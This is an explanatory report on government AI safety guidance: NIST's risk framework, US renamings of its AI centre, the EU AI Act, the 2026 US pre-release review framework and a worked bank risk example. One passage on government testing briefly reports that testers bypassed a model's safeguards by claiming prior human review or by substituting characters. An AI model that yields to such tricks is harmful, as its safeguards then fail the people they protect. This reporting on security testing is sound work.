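# Government guidance on AI safety, security and trustworthiness: what it asks, how to follow it and how to tell whether it works

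## What government AI guidance is and who issues it

Government AI guidance consists of documents in which public agencies recommend how organisations should build, deploy and use artificial intelligence. This guidance creates no legal duty by itself, so each organisation decides whether to follow it. Probably the best-known example is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. Agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have since issued many more documents, on topics ranging from running an office chatbot to testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

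A document's wording usually shows whether it is guidance. The typical verbs in guidance are "should", "can" and "consider". The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft about the most capable models, describes its recommendations as "voluntary guidelines" and lets organisations meet the objectives in whatever manner "they deem appropriate and proportionate" to the risks. Laws use "shall" and carry penalties; under the EU's AI Act of 2024, for example, authorities can fine companies. Technical standards contain requirements that experts, many of them from industry, agree on in committees at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Some of these standards are precise enough for an auditor to certify a company against them. A company's own policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, commits only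 that company, which can rewrite it.

US executive orders are easy to misread here. An order from the president does bind, but mostly it binds federal agencies. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI governance documents, covers Executive Order 14110, President Biden's AI order of October 2023, and AGORA's editors classify it as applying primarily to the government. Orders like this one are where much guidance starts. The president tells an agency to write something, and what the agency writes reaches companies as advice. (A contract or a regulator can later turn the advice into an obligation.)

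### Roles and basic terms

Drafters of AI guidance sort their advice by role because developers, deployers and users control different things. If a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines, the company that trained the underlying model is the developer, the pharmacy that put the model into a product is the deployer, and the customer is the user. The U.S. AI Safety Institute addressed its draft mainly to initial developers because it considered them the best informed about a model's design, able to act early, and in control of how the model is first released to others. It also gave smaller tasks to cloud providers, model-hosting platforms, app stores, outside evaluators, academics, government agencies and the public. These roles can overlap. For example, a pharmacy that retrains the model on its own records takes over part of the developer's work and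 the problems that come with it.

NIST treats trustworthiness as the umbrella term, covering validity and reliability, safety, security, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness. The phrase "safety, security and trustworthiness", common in US documents, therefore names two parts and the whole. A pharmacy chatbot is unsafe if it accidentally tells a parent the wrong dose of children's paracetamol. It is insecure if an attacker can get another customer's prescriptions by hiding instructions in a leaflet that the chatbot reads. Even with both faults fixed, it could still be untrustworthy, for example because it answers well in English but badly in Polish, or because pharmacists can't trace its advice to a source.

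Issuers also use terms differently. The US institute's 2025 draft used "public safety" as shorthand for security, economic security and public health as well as safety in the ordinary sense, so a criminal's use of a model to plan a cyber-attack is a public safety matter under that draft. British officials would more likely call the same case a security matter. Each document's glossary is therefore worth checking before comparing two documents.

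The vocabulary of risk is more settled. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as the pharmacy model's tendency to give a confident dose when the leaflet gives none. Risk combines the probability that a harm occurs with the magnitude of that harm, according to NIST's definition, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute repeated in its glossary. Risk assessment means finding the hazards and estimating those two quantities.

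Suppose customers ask a pharmacy's chatbot 100,000 dosing questions a month and it gets one in a thousand wrong, which makes 100 wrong answers. Most of them would do little damage, but one or two could put a child in hospital, so the number of errors alone is a poor measure of the risk. Mitigation means lowering a risk, and a safeguard is a measure that does so, such as a filter that sends doubtful answers to a pharmacist before the customer sees them. If the filter catches 90 of the 100 errors, the risk from the remaining ten is the residual risk. Somebody at the pharmacy then has to decide whether that risk is acceptable. Voluntary guidance mostly leaves this decision to the organisation.

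The 90 is the least certain number in that example. The institute cautioned in the same draft that mitigations can vary widely in effectiveness, and that organisations should rely on them only as far as empirical evidence supports. If nobody has tested a safeguard, the pharmacy can infer very little from it about its residual risk.

### The main issuers

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurements, standards and voluntary frameworks with industry and researchers. It is not a regulator and cannot fine or inspect AI companies. Its AI centre, now called CAISI, works on the testing and security of commercial models and deals directly with their developers.

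Two other US agencies write mainly about security. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure defend their systems. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The two often publish jointly with foreign counterparts. Both have gained a larger role in work on frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability of their time. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), the president assigned a classified benchmarking process to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and they consult NIST's director, among others.

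In the United Kingdom, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sets AI policy and publishes codes of practice. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, gives technical advice on defending systems. The AI Security Institute, part of DSIT, tests advanced models and publishes research on how to test them. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and ministers renamed it in February 2025.

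Unlike these other bodies, the European Commission has a law to enforce. Its guidelines on the AI Act explain how it interprets duties that companies already have or will soon have. The guidelines add no duties themselves, but ignoring them is riskier than ignoring NIST's guidance, because the Commission may investigate a company using that interpretation.

### The US centre, from the Safety Institute to CAISSI

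The Department of Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and placed it inside NIST. About a year later, in a national security memorandum, Biden made the institute the government's main contact for AI developers on voluntary testing.

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. Within a week he signed another order, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). He also told senior advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked order (Benton Institute, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*). That review covered the AI Safety Institute and its drafts. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce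 dropped "safety" from the institute's name and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

It is less clear how much of the work changed. *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems, which is close to the role Biden had given the Safety Institute. But the emphasis moved towards industry and adoption. In February 2026 CAISI launched an initiative on standards for agents, AI systems that take actions through tools in pursuit of a goal. Two of the three aims listed in ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) are industry-led standards and open-source protocols, and the third is research on the security and identity of agents.

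Chris Fall resigned as the centre's director in July 2026 after three months in the post, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

The latest name came from Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 and the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, a 2 October alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the order applies only to future documents and only as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old words unless somebody amends them. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*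 (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House said it made the change because the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking.

The legal definition did not change. "SI" covers whatever the U.S. Code already defines as artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". An ordinary spam filter arguably qualifies. The Safety Institute copied this definition into the glossary of its draft under Biden, and Trump's January 2025 order cited it too, so it has now outlasted two reversals of policy. It may soon change, however. The new order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to draft a new definition for Congress, which alone can put it into the statute.

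Wiley Rein warned that federal terms could diverge from the "AI" used in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. Federal websites already mix old and new terms. By 30 September, NIST's general page on the subject, which dates from 2017, was titled *Super intelligence*, in NIST's new style, but still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. NASA has also put the new term in the title of an existing explainer, Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024). For now, it helps to search for federal guidance under both terms.

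In 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to NIST's page. The mission statement there still makes the centre industry's primary point of contact for testing and collaborative research, but now refers to "commercial SI systems". Unlike the 2025 renaming, which came with a change of policy, this one so far appears to have changed only the terminology.

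### How an agency drafts guidance

The Safety Institute's draft on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, shows the procedure well, partly because the politics changed while it was under way. The draft originated in Order 14110, in which Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days to produce several sets of guidelines, including one on assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of dual-use foundation models. These are, roughly, general-purpose models capable enough to pose serious risks to security or public health. The institute published a first draft in July 2024 and invited comments.

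Biden issued a second mandate before the revision was ready. His national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 told the institute to issue guidance for AI developers on testing, evaluating and managing risks to "safety, security, and trustworthiness" from the same class of models. The 2023 order had addressed the Secretary of Commerce. The memorandum was more specific, naming the institute itself, the readers it should write for and a list of subtopics. Neither document defined a good test, so the drafters had to work that out, and they admitted in the text that best practices for evaluating models "remain in flux".

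The second draft came out in January 2025. The U.S. AI Safety Institute cited both mandates in the introduction, along with the National AI Initiative Act, the statute behind NIST's AI work. The draft was a large revision that added a section on what parties other than the initial developer can do, an appendix on ways of measuring misuse risk, and two appendices applying the advice to chemical and biological misuse and to cyber misuse. According to a footnote in the chemical and biological appendix, its section numbers may not match those of the main text.

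Commenting on such a draft is simple. AI 800-1 has numbered lines so that commenters can point to exact words, and they send their comments by email. The institute warned that it could release any comment under the Freedom of Information Act. A US agency that makes a binding regulation generally has to respond to significant comments, but NIST doesn't have to do so for voluntary guidance, so a commenter may not get an answer. The surest way to find out what a comment achieved is to compare the two drafts.

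Trump revoked Order 14110 five days after the second draft appeared, so the draft now rests in part on an order that is no longer in force. This matters less than it would for a regulation, because voluntary guidance needs little legal basis and the statute still stands. But losing the mandate probably removes the pressure to finish the document. The "2pd" in its full number stands for "second public draft", so people who cite that version are citing a proposal.

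The procedure has continued through both changes of name. In January 2026 CAISI issued a request for information, which an agency can do before it has a draft, asking for ways to measure and improve the security of agent systems. ANSI gave the closing date as 9 March. On 24 November CAISSI released a new draft for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift studies are experiments that measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it. The Safety Institute's 2025 draft listed them as one way to measure misuse risk. NIST is taking comments on the new draft until 22 February 2027.

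## Which guidance applies, and when voluntary guidance binds

Which guidance applies to an AI system depends mostly on four facts: the organisation's role, the places where people use the system, the sector, and the type of system. A workable procedure is:

1. List every AI system the organisation builds, sells or uses, and write down its role for each one. The same company can be the developer of one system and the deployer of another.
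2. Write down where the customers are, and where the people affected by the system's decisions are. The EU's AI Act reaches companies outside the EU if they sell there or if people there use the system's output.
3. Find the regulator, if any, that already supervises the activity, such as lending or making medical devices, and look for its AI documents.
4. Note the type of system. General-purpose models, agents, and systems that decide about people's jobs or credit all have documents of their own.
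5. Sort the results by force: laws first, then promises the company has made in contracts or by signing a code, then plain advice. Check whether each document is a draft, final or withdrawn.

For a developer that sells access to a frontier model in the United States and the EU, it is easier to determine what applies in the EU, because the guidance there starts from law. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer then has to decide whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

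No US federal statute requires developers to test a model before release. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use national and international standards, including NIST's voluntary documents. The other US items on the list are formally voluntary: a testing agreement with CAISI, the White House's framework for reviewing models before release, and the Safety Institute's unfinished draft on misuse.

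Different guidance applies to a firm that buys its model. Suppose a staffing company in Texas, with 300 employees, uses AI to rank job applicants, including some for clients in Ireland. It can ignore nearly everything written for frontier developers. Its core document is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, plus the profile for generative AI if a language model does the ranking. Employment discrimination law still applies. So does the EU's AI Act, because of the Irish clients, and it lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The Act's duties for high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027, after the EU postponed them this year.

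The company's role under the Act depends on what it bought. If it bought a finished recruitment tool, it is a deployer and must arrange human oversight and keep logs. If it bought access to a general-purpose chatbot and uses it to rank applicants, Article 25 probably makes it the "provider", the Act's term for the party that must document the system and show that it meets the Act's requirements. A provider's duties are much heavier, and a firm could take them on without noticing.

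The company should also plan for losing access to the model. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers the same day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's alert *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of the people using their AI. Most deployers would benefit more from keeping a second model ready than from such controls.

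### How voluntary text gains force

Government purchasing is the most direct way for voluntary guidance to become binding. When an agency writes a guidance document into a contract, the supplier that signs must do what the document recommends. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, reports that US agencies increasingly treat the NIST framework as an expected baseline when they buy. A supplier that breaks such a term can lose the contract, and one that knowingly certifies compliance falsely risks a fraud suit. Large suppliers also pass their terms down to subcontractors, so a firm that has never sold to the government may still be asked about the NIST framework in a customer's questionnaire.

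Supervisors of regulated sectors have a softer method. A bank depends on its supervisor's goodwill for years, so it can't easily brush off a recommendation, even one with no rule behind it. Examiners ask how the bank controls its models, and a bank that has departed from the guidance has to explain why. (The next section takes up a bank supervisor's framework.)

Adoption as a formal standard is slower. A standards body takes the government's text, its committees turn "should" into "shall", and auditors can then check companies against the result. The UK's code on AI cyber security has become a European standard in this way. Some European standards are also harmonised, meaning that they were written at the European Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning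 that authorities assume it meets the matching legal duties unless somebody shows otherwise. According to Dhiman, the slow arrival of these standards was one of the stated reasons for postponing the Act's high-risk duties.

Some state laws have made following guidance part of a legal defence. Under Colorado's original AI Act of 2024, a company accused of a violation had a defence if it had found and fixed the problem itself and otherwise followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation. Colorado repealed and replaced that statute in 2026, so any compliance plan that relies on the defence needs rewriting. A Texas law in force since January 2026 has a similar defence based on NIST's generative AI profile, and the staffing company could use it. Such a defence doesn't require companies to follow the guidance, but it gives those that expect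 action from the attorney general a good reason to.

Under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, developers may rely on the EU code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, to demonstrate that they meet their duties until a harmonised standard exists. This is weaker than the legal presumption of compliance, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards, although people often use that term for the code too. In practice, signatories benefit because the Commission mainly checks whether they follow the code. A developer that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies, and to persuade the Commission that those means are adequate. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both companies have the same duties as full signatories. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching those duties.

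### How the US came to review frontier models

In the United States in 2026, the pressure came from export control, a separate legal power that the government used while officials were still writing the voluntary guidance. That doesn't quite fit any of the routes above.

Testing agreements came first, in 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the tests. On 5 May 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers.

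The centre had completed more than 40 assessments by then, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Developers sometimes give testers a version with reduced safeguards so that they can probe directly for national security risks. The testing has led to product changes at least once. Testers found they could get past Anthropic's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed something, or by substituting characters, and Anthropic fixed both weaknesses. But the centre has no permanent legal standing, and it had just lost its director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, after White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic.

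By then the White House wanted more. In April Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and on 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Under the order, as published in the Federal Register, the NSA director uses the classified benchmarks to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Those benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently not qualify.

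The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The 30 days come before release to those partners, who get the model before the public does, though press summaries often blur this timing. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq. Under section 3(c) of the order, none of this authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

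Ten days later, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company switched both models off for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

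The letter gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned that Fable's safeguards could be bypassed, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. The government did not publish the order or its reasons at the time, so the public account of the technical dispute is mostly Anthropic's.

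Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the most likely legal basis for the directive was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip exporters about specific buyers in China. Applying such a requirement to all foreign nationals, including those living in the US, was unprecedented.

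On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company said it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic also proposed giving government evaluators wider access before release.

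Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August White House staff went through the text with those three and other companies, including Meta and Nvidia. Outsiders know the contents only from people briefed on those meetings. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the text doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the review, the developer's employees have limited access to the model, which is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs.

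Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, singled out the limit on employees as surprising because it seems to restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which many earlier proposals did not cover. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are exempt, but Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies they were considering including them as well.

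### Voluntary framework or licensing system

As written, the framework is voluntary. The order has no penalty for staying out, and the president cited no statute that would allow one. Another Just Security article argued that courts would immediately block a permit scheme without statutory backing. The Congressional Research Service also read the order as stopping short of licensing, and noted that a major developer might decline to take part or that the review might be too short to find the risks. Companies also have their own reasons to take part. Two signed testing agreements in 2024, well before the export-control action. According to a source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces".

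Critics object to that dependence. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together did. The government took one company's models off the market. Two weeks later, a second company held back its launch at the government's request. In July, Axios reported, the administration cleared that company for a broad release.

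Some on the right agree with this left-leaning think tank. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says its author called the order de facto involuntary preapproval as soon as Trump signed it, and treats the June events as confirmation. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. Olaizola Rosenblat's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the order contained the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory.

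The Anthropic episode supports the licensing case less well than critics suggest. Anthropic says it spent the weeks before launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK's institute and private groups, for thousands of hours in total. So the directive doesn't look like a penalty for refusing review, though cooperating didn't protect the company either. The motive for the directive is also unclear, because Anthropic had been in a legal fight with the Department of Defense since February. Conner allows that another administration might have acted similarly.

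Even so, the government showed that it could remove a commercial model within hours, and OpenAI surely had that in mind when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6. Review is probably best described as voluntary in law but risky to refuse. If a developer declined review, launched a covered model anyway and faced no retaliation, the licensing case would look much weaker.

### The dispute over secrecy

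A developer cannot follow guidance it has not seen. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) recounts that the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government first responded with 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduced some of them. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, answering for four agencies and offices, withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total.

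Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the index to those records lists the framework as a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, so officials were apparently clearing partners five weeks before they finished the document that describes how to do it.

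The government defended the secrecy by arguing that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security, that a 2015 law on sharing cyber-threat information protects some of the material, and that the partner lists come from customer lists that companies supplied in confidence. The last argument is partly persuasive, because thieves could use a list of who has early access to a powerful hacking model to choose their targets. There is also a good case for keeping the benchmarks secret, since developers who knew the exact test and threshold could tune a model to score just below it.

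These arguments are much weaker for the definitions and the procedure. The order classifies only the benchmarking. However, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the order doesn't require anyone to publish the framework, so publication was optional.

Secrecy probably hurts smaller developers most. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, and the White House left most open-source developers out of the preview. Nolan found some of them worried that customers would move to closed models that appeared to have government approval. Allies also have to guess at the rules. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework stops a company from sharing a model with a foreign government.

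Other critics fear abuse. The James Madison Institute argued that an administration that can keep a company from earning revenue can extract concessions, including on what a model may say. The public would struggle to notice if the terms were secret. Such abuse is so far hypothetical, but secrecy created a more immediate problem for Congress. Protect Democracy pointed out in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that lawmakers had until 30 September to decide, without seeing the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the government's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, whether to renew legal protections for it.

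Publishing the seven pages with the sensitive parts removed would meet most of these objections. The government says it cannot reasonably separate out any part for release, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on that by 6 November. In the meantime, a developer outside the group can still ask officials whether its model is covered, which is the first function the order gives the framework.

### Guidance elsewhere

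Companies that sell in Asia or Australia meet the same mixture of advice and law, in different proportions.

| Issuer | Main guidance | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Binding rules on generative AI services and on labelling AI content; many public chatbots need a security assessment and a filing with the regulator |
| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework, with editions for generative AI (2024) and agents (January 2026) | No general AI law; a government-backed testing toolkit, AI Verify, and sector regulators |
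| Japan | AI Guidelines for Business (2024, since revised) | The AI Promotion Act of 2025, which has no fines |
| Australia | Guidance for AI Adoption (October 2025), six practices that replaced an earlier set of ten | Existing consumer, privacy and safety law |
| G7 | Hiroshima Process code of conduct (2023), with a reporting scheme run by the OECD since February 2025 | Publicity: developers answer a questionnaire and the OECD publishes the answers |

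China relies most on law. Du (2025), in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, coded policy documents from 2017 to 2024 and found that binding legislation made up 37.9% of the regulatory approaches in the Chinese ones, a share that rose over the period. A Chinese framework document is therefore best read together with the rules it accompanies. The G7 scheme relies least on law. The OECD doesn't audit companies' answers, so the scheme's value to an outsider depends on how frank those answers are.

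### Matching frameworks with a crosswalk

A company that faces several of these documents will not want a separate process for each. A crosswalk is a table that matches the clauses of one framework to those of another. To build one, somebody breaks each document into single requirements and puts the ones about the same subject in a row. The company then writes one internal control for the row and lists the evidence that would satisfy each document. Dhiman's crosswalk of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act has eight such subjects, including these:

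| Subject | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Map and Measure functions | Clause 6.1 and an impact assessment | Article 9 |
| Data quality | Map and Measure functions | Annex A controls on data | Article 10 |
| Monitoring in use | Manage function | Clauses 9 and 10 | Articles 72 and 73 |

If the staffing company turns out to be a provider, the first row can help it a lot. In a single assessment, the company could describe which applicants the ranking might harm and measure how often it does so, then keep that assessment on file for both an ISO auditor and a European authority.

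Entries in the same row aren't interchangeable. An ISO certificate is evidence that the company runs a proper management system, but it doesn't establish that the ranking tool complies with the AI Act. Dhiman calls treating it as proof of compliance "a category error with liability consequences". The documents also govern different things. A company-wide data policy may satisfy the ISO auditor, but Article 10 concerns the data behind this particular tool. A control may therefore cover only part of an article, and the article may need several.

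The AI Act and the NIST framework also use the word "risk" differently. The Act generally treats a recruitment tool as high-risk because recruitment is on its list of high-risk uses. Under the NIST framework, the company measures the tool's risk in context and might find that little remains after its safeguards. Dhiman advises recording both results and never letting a low measured risk override the legal category.

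The monitoring row has a more practical gap. A company can satisfy clause 10 by correcting a fault and improving its process, but Article 73 also requires a provider to report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days. A team that relied on its ISO procedures to tick the row could fix the fault promptly and still break the law by not reporting the incident. Dhiman has not yet tested the scheme in real organisations, so nobody knows how much duplicate work it saves. Anyone who builds a crosswalk should add a column for the requirements in each document that the shared control doesn't cover.

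## Running an organisation-wide risk process with the NIST framework

Once an organisation knows which documents apply, it has to find the risks of each AI system, decide which ones matter and act on them. In the United States, the usual starting point is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which divides this work into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets up the people and rules for managing risk. Under Map, it describes a system and what could go wrong with it. Under Measure, it tests for those problems, and under Manage, it decides what to do about them.

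The four functions contain 72 subcategories in 19 categories. Each subcategory describes a desired outcome in about a sentence, such as "mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems". NIST lists them in its *AI RMF Core* (2023) and warns there that they are not a checklist. An organisation may apply all of them or choose some. Once Govern is in place, it can take the other three functions in any order, although NIST expects most users to begin with Map. NIST also offers practical suggestions in an online companion, the Playbook, which is voluntary too.

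A worked example makes this easier to follow. Suppose a US bank wants an AI lending assistant, built on a language model that it buys from a developer. The assistant reads each loan application, summarises the applicant's finances, recommends approval or refusal, and drafts the letter. A loan officer makes the decision. The bank receives 20,000 applications a year and has ten loan officers, who each get through about eight a day. (The bank is fictional and all its figures are illustrative.)

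### Govern

Govern concerns the whole organisation, so the bank does most of this work before it considers any particular system. Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. The bank puts everyone else's role in writing and trains its staff. It lists the laws that apply, including the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires a lender to give a refused applicant specific reasons. It also plans how to retire a system safely and what to do if a supplier's high-risk system fails.

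At the bank, the chief risk officer owns the policy and the head of consumer lending owns the assistant. Naming one person for each system helps, because a committee can easily assume that the developer, the IT department or the compliance team is dealing with a problem.

The main records are the policy, the list of roles and the inventory of AI systems. The inventory is probably the most useful. For example, if an officer in one branch has been pasting applications into a public chatbot, the later steps won't catch it unless someone has already noticed that the chatbot is in use.

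NIST acknowledges that using the framework will not by itself create the culture or incentives that risk management needs, and that these depend on commitment from senior people.

### Map

Under Map, the bank writes down what the assistant is for, who will use it, whom it affects, what it can't do well and how people will oversee it. NIST wants a mixed group to do this, with some input from outside the team that built or deployed the system. The bank might bring together two loan officers, a specialist in lending discrimination, a security engineer and someone from a consumer group that hears from rejected applicants.

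Their description could fit on two pages. The assistant is meant to cut an officer's time on a file from 40 minutes to 15. Its users are the ten officers. The people affected are the applicants, who never see the assistant and may not know about it. NIST points out that the people a system harms are not always its users. The assistant makes mistakes with badly scanned documents and irregular incomes. It is not allowed to approve a loan, contact an applicant or send a letter.

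The group also has to ask whether the bank needs AI for the job, because NIST wants organisations to consider alternatives. Ordinary software could copy most of the figures from an application form. After mapping, the bank should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

The bank next lists the risks. NIST asks organisations to estimate the likelihood and magnitude of each impact from evidence such as past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and outside feedback, but lets them choose the scale. The bank scores both from 1 to 5, with each step up meaning a tenfold increase. A likelihood of 1 means one event in a hundred years, and 5 means a hundred events a year. A severity of 1 means $1,000 of harm to applicants and the bank together, and 5 means $10 million.

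| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Likelihood × severity | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misstates an applicant's finances and the officer misses it | 5 | 1 | 5 | $100,000 |
| A refusal letter gives the wrong reason | 4 | 2 | 8 | $100,000 |
| The assistant steers officers towards refusing sound applicants from one ethnic group | 2 | 5 | 10 | $1,000,000 |
| The developer leaks applicants' files | 1 | 5 | 5 | $100,000 |
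| The developer withdraws the model without notice | 2 | 3 | 6 | $10,000 |

### Why multiplying the scores misleads

Many organisations multiply the two scores and work down the list from the highest product. NIST describes risk as a function of likelihood and harm, but it doesn't tell anyone to multiply scores from 1 to 5. Doing so is a bad idea because it can rank risks in the wrong order. In the table, the withdrawal of the model (6) ranks above a leak of applicants' files (5), even though the leak's expected harm is ten times as great.

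Such scores are ordinal, meaning they show only order, so a 4 is higher than a 2 but not necessarily twice as high. The bank could just as well have labelled its five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The leak would then score 1 × 16 = 16 and the withdrawal 2 × 4 = 8, which would reverse their order even though nothing about the bank had changed. Because the ranking depends on the choice of labels, it can't be a good guide to spending.

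Adding the scores would be right for this bank's scales. Each step multiplies the true quantity by ten, so the scores work like logarithms, and adding them is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. The sums are 6, 6, 7, 6 and 5, which rank the risks in the same order as the last column. This works only because both scales have equal tenfold steps. Most real scales have levels like "possible" and "major", and adding or multiplying those scores means little. It is better to write down a rough rate and a rough amount of harm, with a range for each.

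Expected harm has limitations too, because it doesn't show how losses are spread over time or who bears them. The misstatements and the leak both come to $100,000 a year, but the misstatements cost about that much every year, while the leak costs nothing for decades and then $10 million at once, which could badly damage a small bank. The bank should look separately at every risk with a severity of 5, whatever its expected harm.

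### Assigning a tier the way a bank examiner would

Likelihood and severity describe single risks. The bank also needs to assign the assistant as a whole to a tier, which determines how much checking it gets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addresses this in a framework for AI that it gave its examiners in 2026, after the order that renamed AI "super intelligence". The framework mostly covers generative AI and agents. Other AI models, such as a conventional credit-scoring model, come under the OCC's separate guidance on model risk, so a bank that uses a scoring model and a lending assistant on the same loan application has to deal with both documents.

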